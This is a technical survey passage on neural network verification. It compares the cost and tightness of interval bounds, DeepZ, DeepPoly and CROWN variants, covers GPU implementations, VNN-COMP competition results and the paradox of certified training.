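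Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) show in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* how much of this structure survives back-substitution. Their example has seven inputs, a convolution of width three, a ReLU layer, and another convolution of width three with three outputs. The outputs' coefficients on the five ReLUs form a matrix with 15 entries, but only nine can be nonzero, and these repeat three weights. Back-substitution through the ReLUs multiplies each coefficient by its ReLU's slope, so the nine are generally all different. Back-substitution through the first convolution then widens each output's window from three ReLUs to five inputs.

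The ReLU step therefore destroys the sharing but preserves the zeros. On a feature map of 32 × 32 positions, losing the sharing means storing 1,024 times as many numbers. Sparsity also helps less as back-substitution goes further back, because each neuron's window grows. With 3 × 3 convolutions that move one position at a time, the window is 21 × 21 after ten layers, which covers 441 of the 1,024 positions. After sixteen layers, a neuron near the middle can depend on the whole map.

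### Skipping stable neurons

DeepPoly needs the interval of a ReLU's input only to choose the lines that bound the ReLU. If a faster method has already shown that the ReLU is stable, DeepPoly doesn't need to relax it, and a tighter interval would change nothing. BoxPoly, a variant of DeepPoly, therefore runs IBP first and back-substitutes only for neurons that may be unstable.

The time BoxPoly saves over DeepPoly depends greatly on how the network was trained. Singh and colleagues ran both methods on two copies of ResNet18, an image network with 558,080 neurons in their version. On the copy trained with verifier bounds, DeepPoly took 8.0 seconds per image and BoxPoly took 0.15. On the copy trained on adversarial examples, DeepPoly took 8.4 seconds and BoxPoly took 5.0, even though the input region was 25 times smaller. Intervals are too loose on ordinary or adversarially trained networks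 to identify many stable neurons.

Back-substitution can also prove a neuron stable before reaching the inputs. The method in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, by Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, first bounds every neuron by linear formulas in the inputs, using a forward pass that takes less computation than back-substitution. At each step of back-substitution, it inserts these formulas into the current row to get a provisional bound. If this bound proves the neuron stable, the method drops the neuron's row and skips its remaining steps.

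They illustrate it on the same small network with a different last layer, in which one neuron computes x9 + x10. Neither x9 nor x10 can be negative, so the forward formulas give the sum a lower bound of 0, and there is no need to go back through the earlier layers.

With n inputs, checking a whole layer by inserting the formulas takes n³ multiplications, as many as a full step of back-substitution for one side of the bounds. If the inputs vary only through a single number, such as a change in brightness, it takes n². Before each check, the method estimates the likely saving and skips the check if it seems to need too much computation. For the smallest brightness changes tested, the method reduced the run time by 39% on ResNet18 and 35% on the deeper ResNet34, with no loss of precision. On a smaller convolutional network with larger changes, where few neurons became stable, it took up to 18%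 longer than ordinary back-substitution.

### Stopping early, and CROWN-IBP

Other ways to reduce the work give up some precision. Singh and colleagues suggest stopping back-substitution early, or carrying it through to the inputs for only some neurons. If it always stops after two steps, the work grows in proportion to depth instead of depth squared. For 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, the count falls from about 2.5 × 10^12 to 1.9 × 10^11. But the skipped steps may be the ones in which terms cancel, as x2 does in the small network.

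CROWN-IBP, the option in auto_LiRPA that takes all hidden intervals from IBP and back-substitutes only from the output, reduces computation much further. Suppose the five-layer network ends in ten class scores instead of 1,000 outputs. Proving robustness requires lower bounds on nine margins, and back-substituting these through four layers takes 9 × 4 × 10^6 = 3.6 × 10^7 multiplications. The hidden intervals take another 8 × 10^6, for a total of 4.4 × 10^7. That is about five times the count for IBP alone, while DeepPoly needs 1.2 × 10^10 on this network.

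CROWN-IBP keeps the relations between neurons in its final pass, but it uses interval bounds to choose the lines that bound each ReLU. In a deep network with ordinary training, these interval bounds are so loose that nearly every ReLU appears unstable, and the final pass can recover little of the lost precision.

### Measured run times

Measured ratios are usually far below these counts. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) needed bounds for 750,000 queries on each network. Each query allowed a chosen set of pixels to take any value. On one MNIST network, DeepPoly took 9.54 times as long as intervals and 8.08 times as long as DeepZ. Even for the smallest network in their study, with seven layers of 200 neurons, n(L - 1)/2 predicts a ratio to intervals of 600. These queries favour DeepZ because it needs few noise symbols when only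 some pixels can change.

Still, Das and colleagues left DeepPoly out of the rest of the study because it was eight or nine times slower than intervals. Intervals took a little over an hour for the 750,000 queries on that network, so DeepPoly would have taken about ten hours.

Intervals need less arithmetic than DeepZ, but they can run slower in some software. On the study's convolutional MNIST network, one set of queries took 8,752 seconds with intervals and 4,781 with DeepZ. The difference most likely comes from how the program handles convolutions.

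The comparison is fairer when every method runs in the same system. Singh and colleagues built Scepter, which generates verifier code for a given method and network architecture. They tested it on eight methods and 44 networks, using a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The table gives Scepter's times for nine of the networks in milliseconds per image, with the ratio to the time for interval bounds in brackets.

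| Network | Neurons | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 | 210 | 0.0185 | 0.0286 (1.5) | 0.0213 (1.2) | 0.0306 (1.7) |
| 9 layers of 200 | 1,610 | 0.0295 | 0.0524 (1.8) | 0.122 (4.1) | 0.212 (7.2) |
| 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 0.0440 | 0.0699 (1.6) | 0.355 (8.1) | 0.660 (15) |
| 7 layers of 1,024 | 6,144 | 0.341 | 0.423 (1.2) | 3.52 (10) | 6.34 (19) |
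| Large convolutional (MNIST) | 48,064 | 0.461 | 0.740 (1.6) | 16.7 (36) | 11.9 (26) |
| ResNet18 | 558,080 | 78.9 | 86.4 (1.1) | 20,745 (263) | 8,017 (102) |
| ResNet34 | 967,680 | 117 | 132 (1.1) | did not finish | 45,465 (389) |
| ResNet50 | 2,940,928 | 129 | 156 (1.2) | did not finish | 189,889 (1,472) |
| VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 2,381 | 2,396 (1.0) | did not finish | 908,540 (382) |

Over all 44 networks, DeepPoly's geometric mean running time was 12 times that of intervals. On the 41 networks where DeepZ finished, both DeepZ and DeepPoly took about nine times as long as intervals on average. CROWN-IBP never took more than twice as long as intervals, and on the largest networks it took almost the same time.

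For the fully connected networks with 200 or more neurons per layer, DeepPoly took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as DeepZ, close to the factor of two in the counts. But on ResNet18, DeepZ took 2.6 times as long as DeepPoly, probably because DeepZ has to keep the symbols from all earlier ReLU layers at once, while DeepPoly's back-substitution processes one earlier layer at a time and can split the neurons into groups.

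### Why the counts overstate the gap

For the network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, DeepPoly needs about 3,000 times as many multiplications as intervals, but its measured run time is only 19 times as long. Dividing the counts by the run times gives about 7 trillion multiplications per second for DeepPoly and about 40 billion for intervals.

The difference arises because a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units can only work as fast as data reaches them from memory. When IBP processes one image, it uses each weight twice, once for the centre and once for the radius. DeepPoly multiplies each weight by coefficients for a thousand neurons, so it does far more arithmetic for every number it fetches. Processing many images together helps IBP, because they share the weights, but its matrix products are still much smaller than DeepPoly's.

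Each operation that the main processor starts on the GPU also adds a fixed delay. On the network with 210 neurons, this delay probably accounts for most of the running time, which would explain why all four methods finish within a factor of two of one another.

These effects help less once DeepPoly's matrices are large enough to fully occupy the GPU. Beyond that size, runtime grows with the number of multiplications, and the ratio of DeepPoly's runtime to that of intervals rises into the hundreds. On ResNet50, DeepPoly took just over three minutes for one image, while intervals took about an eighth of a second. Even this ratio is far below what the formula for fully connected layers would give, because convolutions are sparse.

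### From GPUPoly to Scepter

ERAN, the analyser from the group that developed DeepZ and DeepPoly, runs these methods on CPUs. GPUPoly brought DeepPoly to GPUs in 2021. It computes coefficients only for the neurons that can influence the one it is bounding, and processes many neurons in parallel. auto_LiRPA also makes use of the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a window of the layer's input.

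These programs have to work for any architecture, so before each multiplication they work out which coefficients can be nonzero and how to store the result. The CPU does this while the GPU sits idle, and repeats it for every new input. Because the answers depend almost entirely on the architecture, Scepter works them out once and generates a program that contains only the numerical operations. That program can be reused for other inputs and even other weights.

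Scepter, which builds on an earlier system called Neuton, ran DeepPoly 87 times and DeepZ 522 times as fast as ERAN on ordinary processors. In tests on ten networks, doing the bookkeeping in advance made Neuton's version of DeepPoly 10.6 times faster, and a standard compiler then made it another 1.8 times faster. These two changes leave the bounds the same in exact arithmetic, so a timing comparison between two verification methods can easily reflect software quality more than the methods themselves.

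On GPUs, Scepter ran DeepPoly on average 5.69 times as fast as auto_LiRPA and 6.57 times as fast as GPUPoly, counting only the networks that both systems in each comparison completed. It was 8.5 times as fast as auto_LiRPA on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons but only 1.95 times as fast on those with 100,000 to a million, where arithmetic takes up more of the running time. Scepter was the only DeepPoly implementation in the comparison to complete ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, or VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network that any other implementation completed was ResNet34, on which GPUPoly took 492 seconds per image and Scepter took 45.

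To fit such networks into memory, Scepter bounds neurons in groups and discards each group's coefficients before starting the next. With DeepPoly, peak memory was 1.4 times Scepter's for auto_LiRPA and 11 times Scepter's for IVAN, another verifier. With interval bounds, both were within 10% of Scepter. The choice of software can therefore affect whether a relational method has enough memory to run, though it makes little difference to memory use for interval bounds.

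Computing bounds faster can also let a verifier prove more properties, because it can split the input region into more pieces in the same time. Singh and colleagues tested this on 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. With the same splitting procedure and DeepPoly bounds, auto_LiRPA settled 12 properties within 25 seconds each, and Scepter settled all 80.

### The cost of allowing for rounding

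The counts so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In single precision, which uses four bytes per number, a multiplication can have a relative error of about 6 × 10^-8. For a sum of 1,000 products, the total error can reach about 6 × 10^-5 times the sum of the products' absolute values. The computed margin may therefore be slightly above zero when the true margin is negative.

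Interval bounds can account for rounding error with almost no extra arithmetic. To get a lower bound, the verifier multiplies positive weights by the inputs' lower bounds and negative weights by the inputs' upper bounds, and rounds every result down. For an upper bound, it swaps the input bounds and rounds up. Computing both takes 2n² multiplications per layer, the same as the version with centres and radii.

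A relational verifier must account for rounding in its coefficients as well as its final numbers. If DeepPoly's back-substitution stores coefficients as small intervals, as DeepZ does, every coefficient takes two numbers and every product with a weight takes two multiplications. The count in the example doubles to 4 × 10^10, and the memory for the coefficients doubles too. When two large coefficients nearly cancel, their rounding errors remain and can be large compared with the difference, so the precision that relational bounds gain from cancellation is the most exposed to rounding.

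On GPUs, the usual matrix routines round to the nearest floating-point number and add terms in whatever order is fastest. A sound verifier has to use routines that round outward instead, or widen the bounds afterwards by enough to cover the rounding error. It must also account for rounding in the network itself, which may add terms in a different order. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to be sound under floating-point arithmetic. The proof that Scepter preserves the original bounds covers only exact arithmetic, so Scepter's run times do not show how long DeepPoly takes with floating-point soundness.

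## What the extra precision buys in verification

Relational bounds help most on networks that were not trained to be verifiable. On one ordinarily trained MNIST network, CROWN proved robustness to perturbations more than four times as large, on average, as those interval bounds could handle. On a network trained with interval bounds, plain interval bounds proved more than either CROWN or DeepZ. In branch and bound, tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems, and the leading complete verifiers all use relational bounds.

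### Certified share against perturbation size

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five methods on the same set of trained networks. For each network, they chose 100 values of ε and plotted the percentage of test images that each method could prove robust at each value. They measured tightness by the area under this curve, which is larger for a tighter method.

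Each image counts towards the curve up to the largest ε at which the method can prove it robust. The area divided by 100 is therefore the average of this largest ε over all test images, with each value capped at the end of the tested range. This assumes that a method that succeeds at one ε also succeeds at every smaller one. The table gives the areas for three of their eight networks, all convolutional.

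| Method | MNIST, ordinary training | MNIST, adversarial training at ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 1.94 | 0.02 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 10.45 | 0.09 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 8.85 | 0.04 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 20.97 | 0.25 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 22.75 | 0.28 |

On the first network, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average ε was 0.0073 for intervals and 0.0336 for CROWN. hBox improves on intervals only by keeping affine layers exact, which more than doubles the area. CROWN's adjustable lower slope adds only 12% to DeepZ's area.

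CROWN's area is about 12 times that of intervals on the adversarially trained network and 14 times on the CIFAR-10 network. CROWN-IBP gains little on CIFAR-10 because it takes its hidden intervals from IBP. CROWN ranked first, DeepZ second and intervals last on all eight networks. The order of hBox and CROWN-IBP varied between networks.

Even the tightest of these methods can leave most of a network's robustness unproven. On the adversarially trained network, an attack at ε = 0.3 failed on 91.0% of the test images, but CROWN proved only 11.9% robust.

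In the original DeepPoly evaluation, Singh and colleagues (2019) also found that the gain over DeepZ varied. On a dense MNIST network at ε = 0.01, DeepPoly proved robustness for 69% of the images, compared with 46% for DeepZ, and was faster. On a large convolutional network at ε = 0.3, DeepPoly proved 43% and DeepZ 37%, but DeepPoly took 88 seconds per image and DeepZ 17. GPU implementations now run DeepPoly on networks of similar size in a fraction of a second.

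### Why intervals suffice on networks trained with them

Jovanović and colleagues also tested networks with methods other than the one used to train them. The next table shows the share of MNIST test images that each method proved robust at ε = 0.3, for two networks with the same convolutional architecture. The paper's own table appears to have the DeepZ and CROWN headings swapped, judging by the paper's main results, so the columns here are labelled to match those results.

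| Trained with | Intervals | hBox | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 86.8% | 86.8% | 64.9% | 12.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepZ | 0.4% | 25.8% | 60.9% | 69.8% | 74.0% |

An attack on the first network failed on 89.7% of the images, so no verifier could prove more than that, and intervals came within three percentage points of it. hBox proved no more than intervals, which suggests that almost no cancellation was left for exact affine layers to capture. DeepZ and CROWN probably did worse because their relaxations can let a ReLU's output fall below zero, as DeepZ's did in the small network. Intersecting their bounds with interval bounds would let both prove at least 86.8%.

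Mao and colleagues use propagation tightness, the ratio of the smallest possible radius to the interval radius. This ratio explains why so little cancellation remains. They call a network propagation invariant if the ratio is 1 for every input box.

For two linear layers, W1 followed by W2, each path from input j to output i passes through one hidden neuron k and has effect W2_ik · W1_kj. The true effect of the input is the sum of these products, while interval bounds add their absolute values. The two totals have the same magnitude if and only if no two paths from the same input to the same output have opposite signs.

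The small network without its ReLUs fails this test because the two paths from x2 to x7 have opposite signs. Changing the second layer's weights cannot fix this unless some of them become zero. The weights from x3 and x4 to x7 would need the same sign because x1 enters both neurons with the same sign, but they would also need opposite signs because x2 enters those neurons with opposite signs.

Mao and colleagues show that if a two-layer linear network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights meets this condition, the signs in one row and one column of the product W2W1 determine all the others. For d = 100, this leaves 199 free signs out of 10,000. Every output must then respond to the inputs with the same pattern of signs or its reverse. This limits what the network can learn, which is consistent with the lower accuracy of networks trained with interval bounds.

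Training with interval bounds pushes a network towards this condition because the loss depends on the radius |W2||W1|ε. Two paths of opposite sign both add to this radius but partly cancel in the output, so weakening both lowers the loss while changing the output relatively little.

For networks with ReLUs, Mao and colleagues measure tightness locally. If no ReLU receives exactly 0 at an input, a small enough perturbation leaves the same ReLUs active, so the network is linear near that input. The two radii can then be computed from the weight matrices after removing the inactive neurons. Only networks trained with interval bounds came close to 1 on this measure.

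### What intervals can prove in principle

Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that any continuous function on a closed, bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within any chosen positive error of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. Jovanović and colleagues cite this theorem as evidence that certified training falls far short of what is theoretically possible.

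Mirman and colleagues proved two limits that seem to contradict it. Interval bounds for the absolute value function cannot be exact, and for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness claim about those points that intervals cannot prove.

The results are compatible because Baader and colleagues fix the function and the error before choosing the network, while Mirman and colleagues fix the network before choosing the claim. For example, some network approximates the absolute value function and has interval bounds within 0.01 of the true range. Interval analysis of that network can prove any bound on the function that holds with a margin above 0.01, but it will fail on some claims with smaller margins. Reducing the error to 0.001 requires a different network, for which interval analysis will fail on other claims. Neither theorem shows whether training can find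 a suitable network.

### Many cheap bounds or a few tight ones

Branch and bound can split a problem either by halving one input's interval or by treating an unstable ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other. The running time is roughly the number of subproblems times the time needed to bound each one. In the Scepter measurements, DeepPoly took on average 12 times as long as intervals, so it saves time if it reduces the number of subproblems by more than a factor of 12. Each level of splitting can double the number of subproblems, so ending the search four levels earlier is enough. Even on ResNet34, where DeepPoly took 389 times as long, nine levels would be enough.

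Suppose we want to prove that x7 in the small network never exceeds 2.1, when its true maximum is 2. On a piece of the input region where x1 reaches 1 and the interval of x2 has width w, intervals give an upper bound of 2 + w, so they need the range of x2 cut into 20 pieces. DeepPoly needs only four pieces, made by cutting the range of x1 at 0, 0.67 and 0.9. To prove that x7 never exceeds 2.01, intervals need 200 pieces and DeepPoly needs seven.

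The gap widens because the error in interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to the size of the piece, even on pieces where every ReLU is stable. DeepPoly is exact on those pieces, so it needs small pieces only near inputs where a ReLU changes state.

Splitting ReLUs makes the difference starker. With DeepPoly, three cases prove that x7 never exceeds 2:

- If x3 is negative, x5 is 0 and x7 is at most 0.5·x4 + 1, which is at most 2.
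- If x3 is positive and x4 is negative, x7 equals x3, which is at most 2.
- If both are positive, x7 equals 2·x1, which is at most 2.

Intervals cannot prove the last case. They give x3 and x4 the range [0, 2] and their sum the range [0, 4], even though no ReLU is left to approximate. A verifier that uses only intervals therefore has to split the input region into pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This may be acceptable for a controller with six inputs, but not for an image with hundreds of pixels.

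A linear bound also helps the verifier decide where to split. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) start from the lower bound on the margin as a linear function of the inputs. Setting each input to the end of its interval that minimizes this function gives a candidate counterexample with almost no extra computation. If the real network satisfies the property there, the verifier can check which ReLUs have the loosest relaxations at that point.

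In one example, two unstable ReLUs have equal influence on the output. The first has inputs in [-2, 18] and the second in [-4, 4], so a rule based on width would split the first. At the candidate point, however, their inputs are 8 and 0. The upper line there is 1 above the first ReLU and 2 above the second, so splitting the second removes twice as much error. This method needs coefficients on the inputs, which interval bounds do not contain.

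Computing the same bounds faster also helps, because the verifier can handle more pieces in the time allowed. Scepter proved 68 more properties than auto_LiRPA this way in the drone-controller experiment by Singh and colleagues.

### α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, tunes the lower slopes as α-CROWN does, and adds cutting planes where they help. For smaller networks, it can also pass α-CROWN's intervals to a mixed-integer solver.

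The β in the name refers to multipliers for the splits. Back-substitution normally considers the entire input box, even when the current case allows only part of it. In the small network, take the case where x3 and x4 are both negative. Since x3 + x4 = 2·x1, x1 must be negative too, but the box alone gives x1 ≤ 1. Subtracting β times each negative neuron can only raise an upper bound, so for any β that is not negative

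x1 ≤ x1 - β·x3 - β·x4 = (1 - 2β)·x1.

At β = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0, the exact bound. α,β-CROWN can tune these multipliers together with the slopes, just as GCP-CROWN can tune the multipliers for its cuts. The multipliers also help with the empty cases that plain back-substitution could not detect. If the linear constraints contradict each other, suitable multipliers can push the bound as far as the proof requires.

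α,β-CROWN usually leaves one source of looseness in place during the search. According to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, existing verifiers compute the hidden neurons' intervals once at the start and then tune only the bound on the output. A split can make the hidden intervals much tighter, but recomputing them for every subproblem would take too long, because hidden neurons can outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude.

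### What Clip-and-Verify adds

Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, tightens the intervals of hidden neurons without repeating back-substitution for all of them. It uses linear inequalities that the verifier already has, either from splits or from the bound on the output.

The simpler of its two methods, relaxed clipping, uses these inequalities to shrink the input box. Suppose the verifier must prove that x7 never exceeds 2.5 in the small network. DeepPoly gives x7 ≤ x1 + 2, so any counterexample must have x1 above 0.5. The verifier can therefore shrink the range of x1 to [0.5, 1].

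It then evaluates the stored formulas for x3 and x4 on the smaller box, which narrows both ranges from [-2, 2] to [-0.5, 2]. The upper lines of the ReLUs now have slope 0.8, and together they give

x7 ≤ 0.8·(x3 + 0.5) + 0.8·(x4 + 0.5) = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the claim without a split. The refinement by Yang and colleagues uses the same reasoning but finds the remaining inputs with a linear programming solver. For one inequality, relaxed clipping calculates each new end of the box with a formula, in time proportional to the number of inputs. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues found that propagating all the bounds again could take 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the stored formulas on the new box took 0.3 seconds.

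Complete clipping uses the inequality directly when it bounds a neuron, so it loses nothing by replacing the remaining region with a box. To minimise a·x + c over the inputs that satisfy g·x + h ≤ 0, it adds β times the left-hand side of the inequality. For a box with centre x0 and radii ε_j, the lower bound becomes

(a + βg)·x0 - Σ |a_j + βg_j|·ε_j + c + βh.

This is piecewise linear in β, and its only local maximum is the global one. Its slope can change only where some a_j + βg_j is zero, so sorting these values of β is enough to find the exact optimum. With several inequalities, complete clipping adjusts one multiplier at a time and may stop short of the optimum, but the bound remains sound.

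Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver, limited to ten iterations. A round took 0.0028 seconds with complete clipping and 2.47 seconds with Gurobi, with similar accuracy. On some benchmarks, Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%.

### Results from the verification competitions

The annual VNN-COMP competition tests complete verifiers and other tools on the same benchmarks and on machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. In the main track, the highest possible total was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

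The table combines the 2025 scores from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) with the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues. The 2025 scores use the stricter of two rules for accepting counterexamples. Star sets, which appear in two rows, generalise zonotopes by allowing linear inequalities between the symbols.

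| Tool | 2025 score | 2026 score | Properties proved in 2026 | Main bounding method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | Linear bounds with tuned slopes, cutting planes |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | Zonotopes |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | Abstraction and linear programming within a logic-based search |
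| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | Star sets |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 878 | Zonotopes |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 544 | CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting |
| Agate | – | 0 | 254 | Intervals with input splitting |

Both reports conclude that the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs. Vibecheck, a new entrant, came second in 2026. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

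Agate, which relied on plain intervals and input splitting, proved about an eighth as many properties as α,β-CROWN. This comparison puts intervals at a disadvantage because Agate was an early implementation and did not enter every benchmark. Its score of 0 reflects 955 wrong or unsupported answers, and its developer reported a bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Errors affected other scores too. NeuralSAT, which had 94 wrong or unsupported answers, scored lower than PyRAT despite proving more properties.

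Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives some idea of how much branch and bound adds. SuperSimple computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds with the same library but never splits a problem. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. However, SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and the designers of several image benchmarks had removed problems that a CROWN-style bound could solve. Bounding without splitting would do better on an unfiltered set of problems.

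Training with interval bounds does not always remove the need for a complete verifier. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six image networks whose training combined interval bounds with adversarial examples. Before the competition, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties.

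The share of properties left undecided depended strongly on ε. For two CIFAR-10 networks with the same wide architecture, it was 14.3% for the one trained for ε = 2/255 and 1.3% for the one trained for ε = 8/255. Mao and colleagues found that mixed training methods raise tightness less than training on interval bounds alone, and that the increase depends on the size of the propagated region and the weight of the interval loss. Looser bounds could therefore explain why the network trained for the smaller ε is harder to verify.

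## Training on a verifier's bound: intervals against tighter methods

Certified training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss computed from a verifier's bounds, so that the verifier can later prove more about the network. In most experiments with large perturbations, networks trained on interval bounds reach the highest certified accuracy, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case and so should make better training objectives. With small perturbations the results are mixed.

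### From a bound to a loss

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. If m_i is the margin of the correct class over wrong class i, the loss for one input is

ln(1 + Σ exp(-m_i)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The loss is close to zero when every margin is large, and it rises whenever a margin falls.

Certified training replaces each margin in the loss with the verifier's lower bound on that margin over the input region. Lowering a margin can only raise the loss, so the resulting loss is at least as high as the loss at any permitted input. Gowal and colleagues describe the same step using worst-case scores, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound.

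The small network from the earlier sections has two classes and a smallest true margin of 1, so its worst-case loss is 0.31. DeepPoly and interval bounds with the merged last layer both give this margin exactly. DeepZ's bound of 0.25 gives a loss of 0.58, and CROWN's bound of -1 gives 1.31. The choice of verifier alone can change the loss by a factor of four.

With more than two classes, even exact margins can overstate the worst-case loss. Different wrong classes may have their smallest margins at different inputs, but the formula combines these margins as if one input produced them all.

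To train on this loss, a machine learning library differentiates through the entire bound computation. With intervals, this adds little work. An affine layer's new radius is |W|r, so increasing |W_ij| widens neuron i's interval in proportion to r_j, and the gradient counteracts that widening. With DeepPoly, the gradient also has to pass through the slopes of the ReLU bounds. Those slopes depend on intervals from earlier back-substitutions, so the library must store the coefficient matrices from all of them.

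Interval bounds are so loose on an untrained network that starting at the full perturbation size often makes training diverge. Gowal and colleagues therefore minimise

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 - κ) · (worst-case loss).

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and raises ε to its target. At ε = 0 the two losses are equal, so the first steps are ordinary training.

### Adversarial training minimises a lower bound

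Adversarial training approximates the worst-case loss from the other side. An attack starts somewhere in the input region, repeatedly moves in a direction that raises the loss, and returns to the region whenever it leaves. The training algorithm then updates the weights using the loss at the input the attack found. No single input can have a loss above the maximum, so

loss at the attack's input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from the verifier's margins.

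Reducing the loss on the inputs an attack finds does not guarantee a lower worst-case loss, since the attack may have missed a worse input. A verifier gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so training can lower that bound instead, although the weights that minimise the bound may not minimise the worst-case loss.

Gowal and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with an interval-trained one on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The adversarially trained network misclassified 0.70% of unmodified test images and 3.73% under attack, but an exact solver could not prove a useful upper bound on its worst-case error in the time allowed. The interval-trained network misclassified more images, 1.66% unmodified and 6.12% under attack, but the solver proved that its worst-case error was at most 8.05%.

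Certified training loses more accuracy on harder datasets. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared it with adversarial training, using a strong collection of attacks, in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. On CIFAR-10, even the best certified training method had an error up to 25 percentage points higher than adversarial training on unmodified images and up to 15 points higher under attack. However, only certified training aims to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove.

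### Why a tighter bound should train better

Jovanović and colleagues prove that tightness would always help if training worked perfectly. Suppose relaxation A is strictly tighter than relaxation B, meaning that A's bounds are tighter on every network. Then A certifies every input that B certifies. Write C(θ, A) for the share of inputs that A certifies on a network with weights θ, and let θ_A and θ_B be the weights that maximise this share for A and for B. Then

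C(θ_B, B) ≤ C(θ_B, A) ≤ C(θ_A, A).

The first inequality holds because A certifies everything B does on the same network. The second holds because no weights give A a higher certified accuracy than θ_A. So the best certified accuracy reachable with A is at least as high as the best reachable with B.

The theorem assumes that the optimiser finds the best weights. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find them, so it may stop at worse weights with A than with B.

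Few pairs of relaxations meet the theorem's other condition. Among the methods Jovanović and colleagues compare, hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, but DeepZ and CROWN are strictly tighter only if the verifier intersects their bounds with interval bounds.

### The first evidence for intervals

Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018 that interval training beat a tighter method, a scalable version of Wong and Kolter's that uses the same ReLU strip as DeepZ. They checked the networks trained with each method using the same exact solver. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the proved upper bound on the error was 8.05% for interval training and 26.92% for the tighter method. At ε = 0.1 the difference was much smaller, 2.23% against 3.01%.

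A better verifier could not have closed the gap at ε = 0.3. The network trained with the tighter bound had a verified error of 26.92%, and an attack on it already produced an error of 26.16%, so a better verifier could have lowered the verified error by at most 0.76 percentage points.

The speed of interval training may have helped its results, however. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with intervals, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with the tighter method. Gowal and colleagues could therefore tune interval training extensively and use it on an architecture too large for the tighter method, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results came from the bound itself.

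### Five relaxations on four datasets

Jovanović and colleagues made a more even comparison by training the same architectures with five relaxations. On MNIST they tuned each method's training settings, including the learning rate, the size of the training perturbation and how long it took to increase to that size. They certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, which is usually the best of the five for that network.

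The table gives certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (clothing pictures), and at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). CROWN-IBP here means training with the CROWN-IBP bound throughout. Another scheme of the same name gradually switches to interval bounds during training.

| Relaxation | MNIST, dense | MNIST, convolutional | FashionMNIST, dense | FashionMNIST, convolutional | SVHN, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
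|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 74.0% | 86.8% | 40.4% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 57.0% | 83.7% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 70.5% | 75.4% | 41.1% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| CROWN | 57.3% | 70.2% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |
| DeepZ | 64.2% | 69.8% | 35.0% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |

Intervals came first in five of the six columns, although they are the loosest of the five relaxations on networks without certified training. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training.

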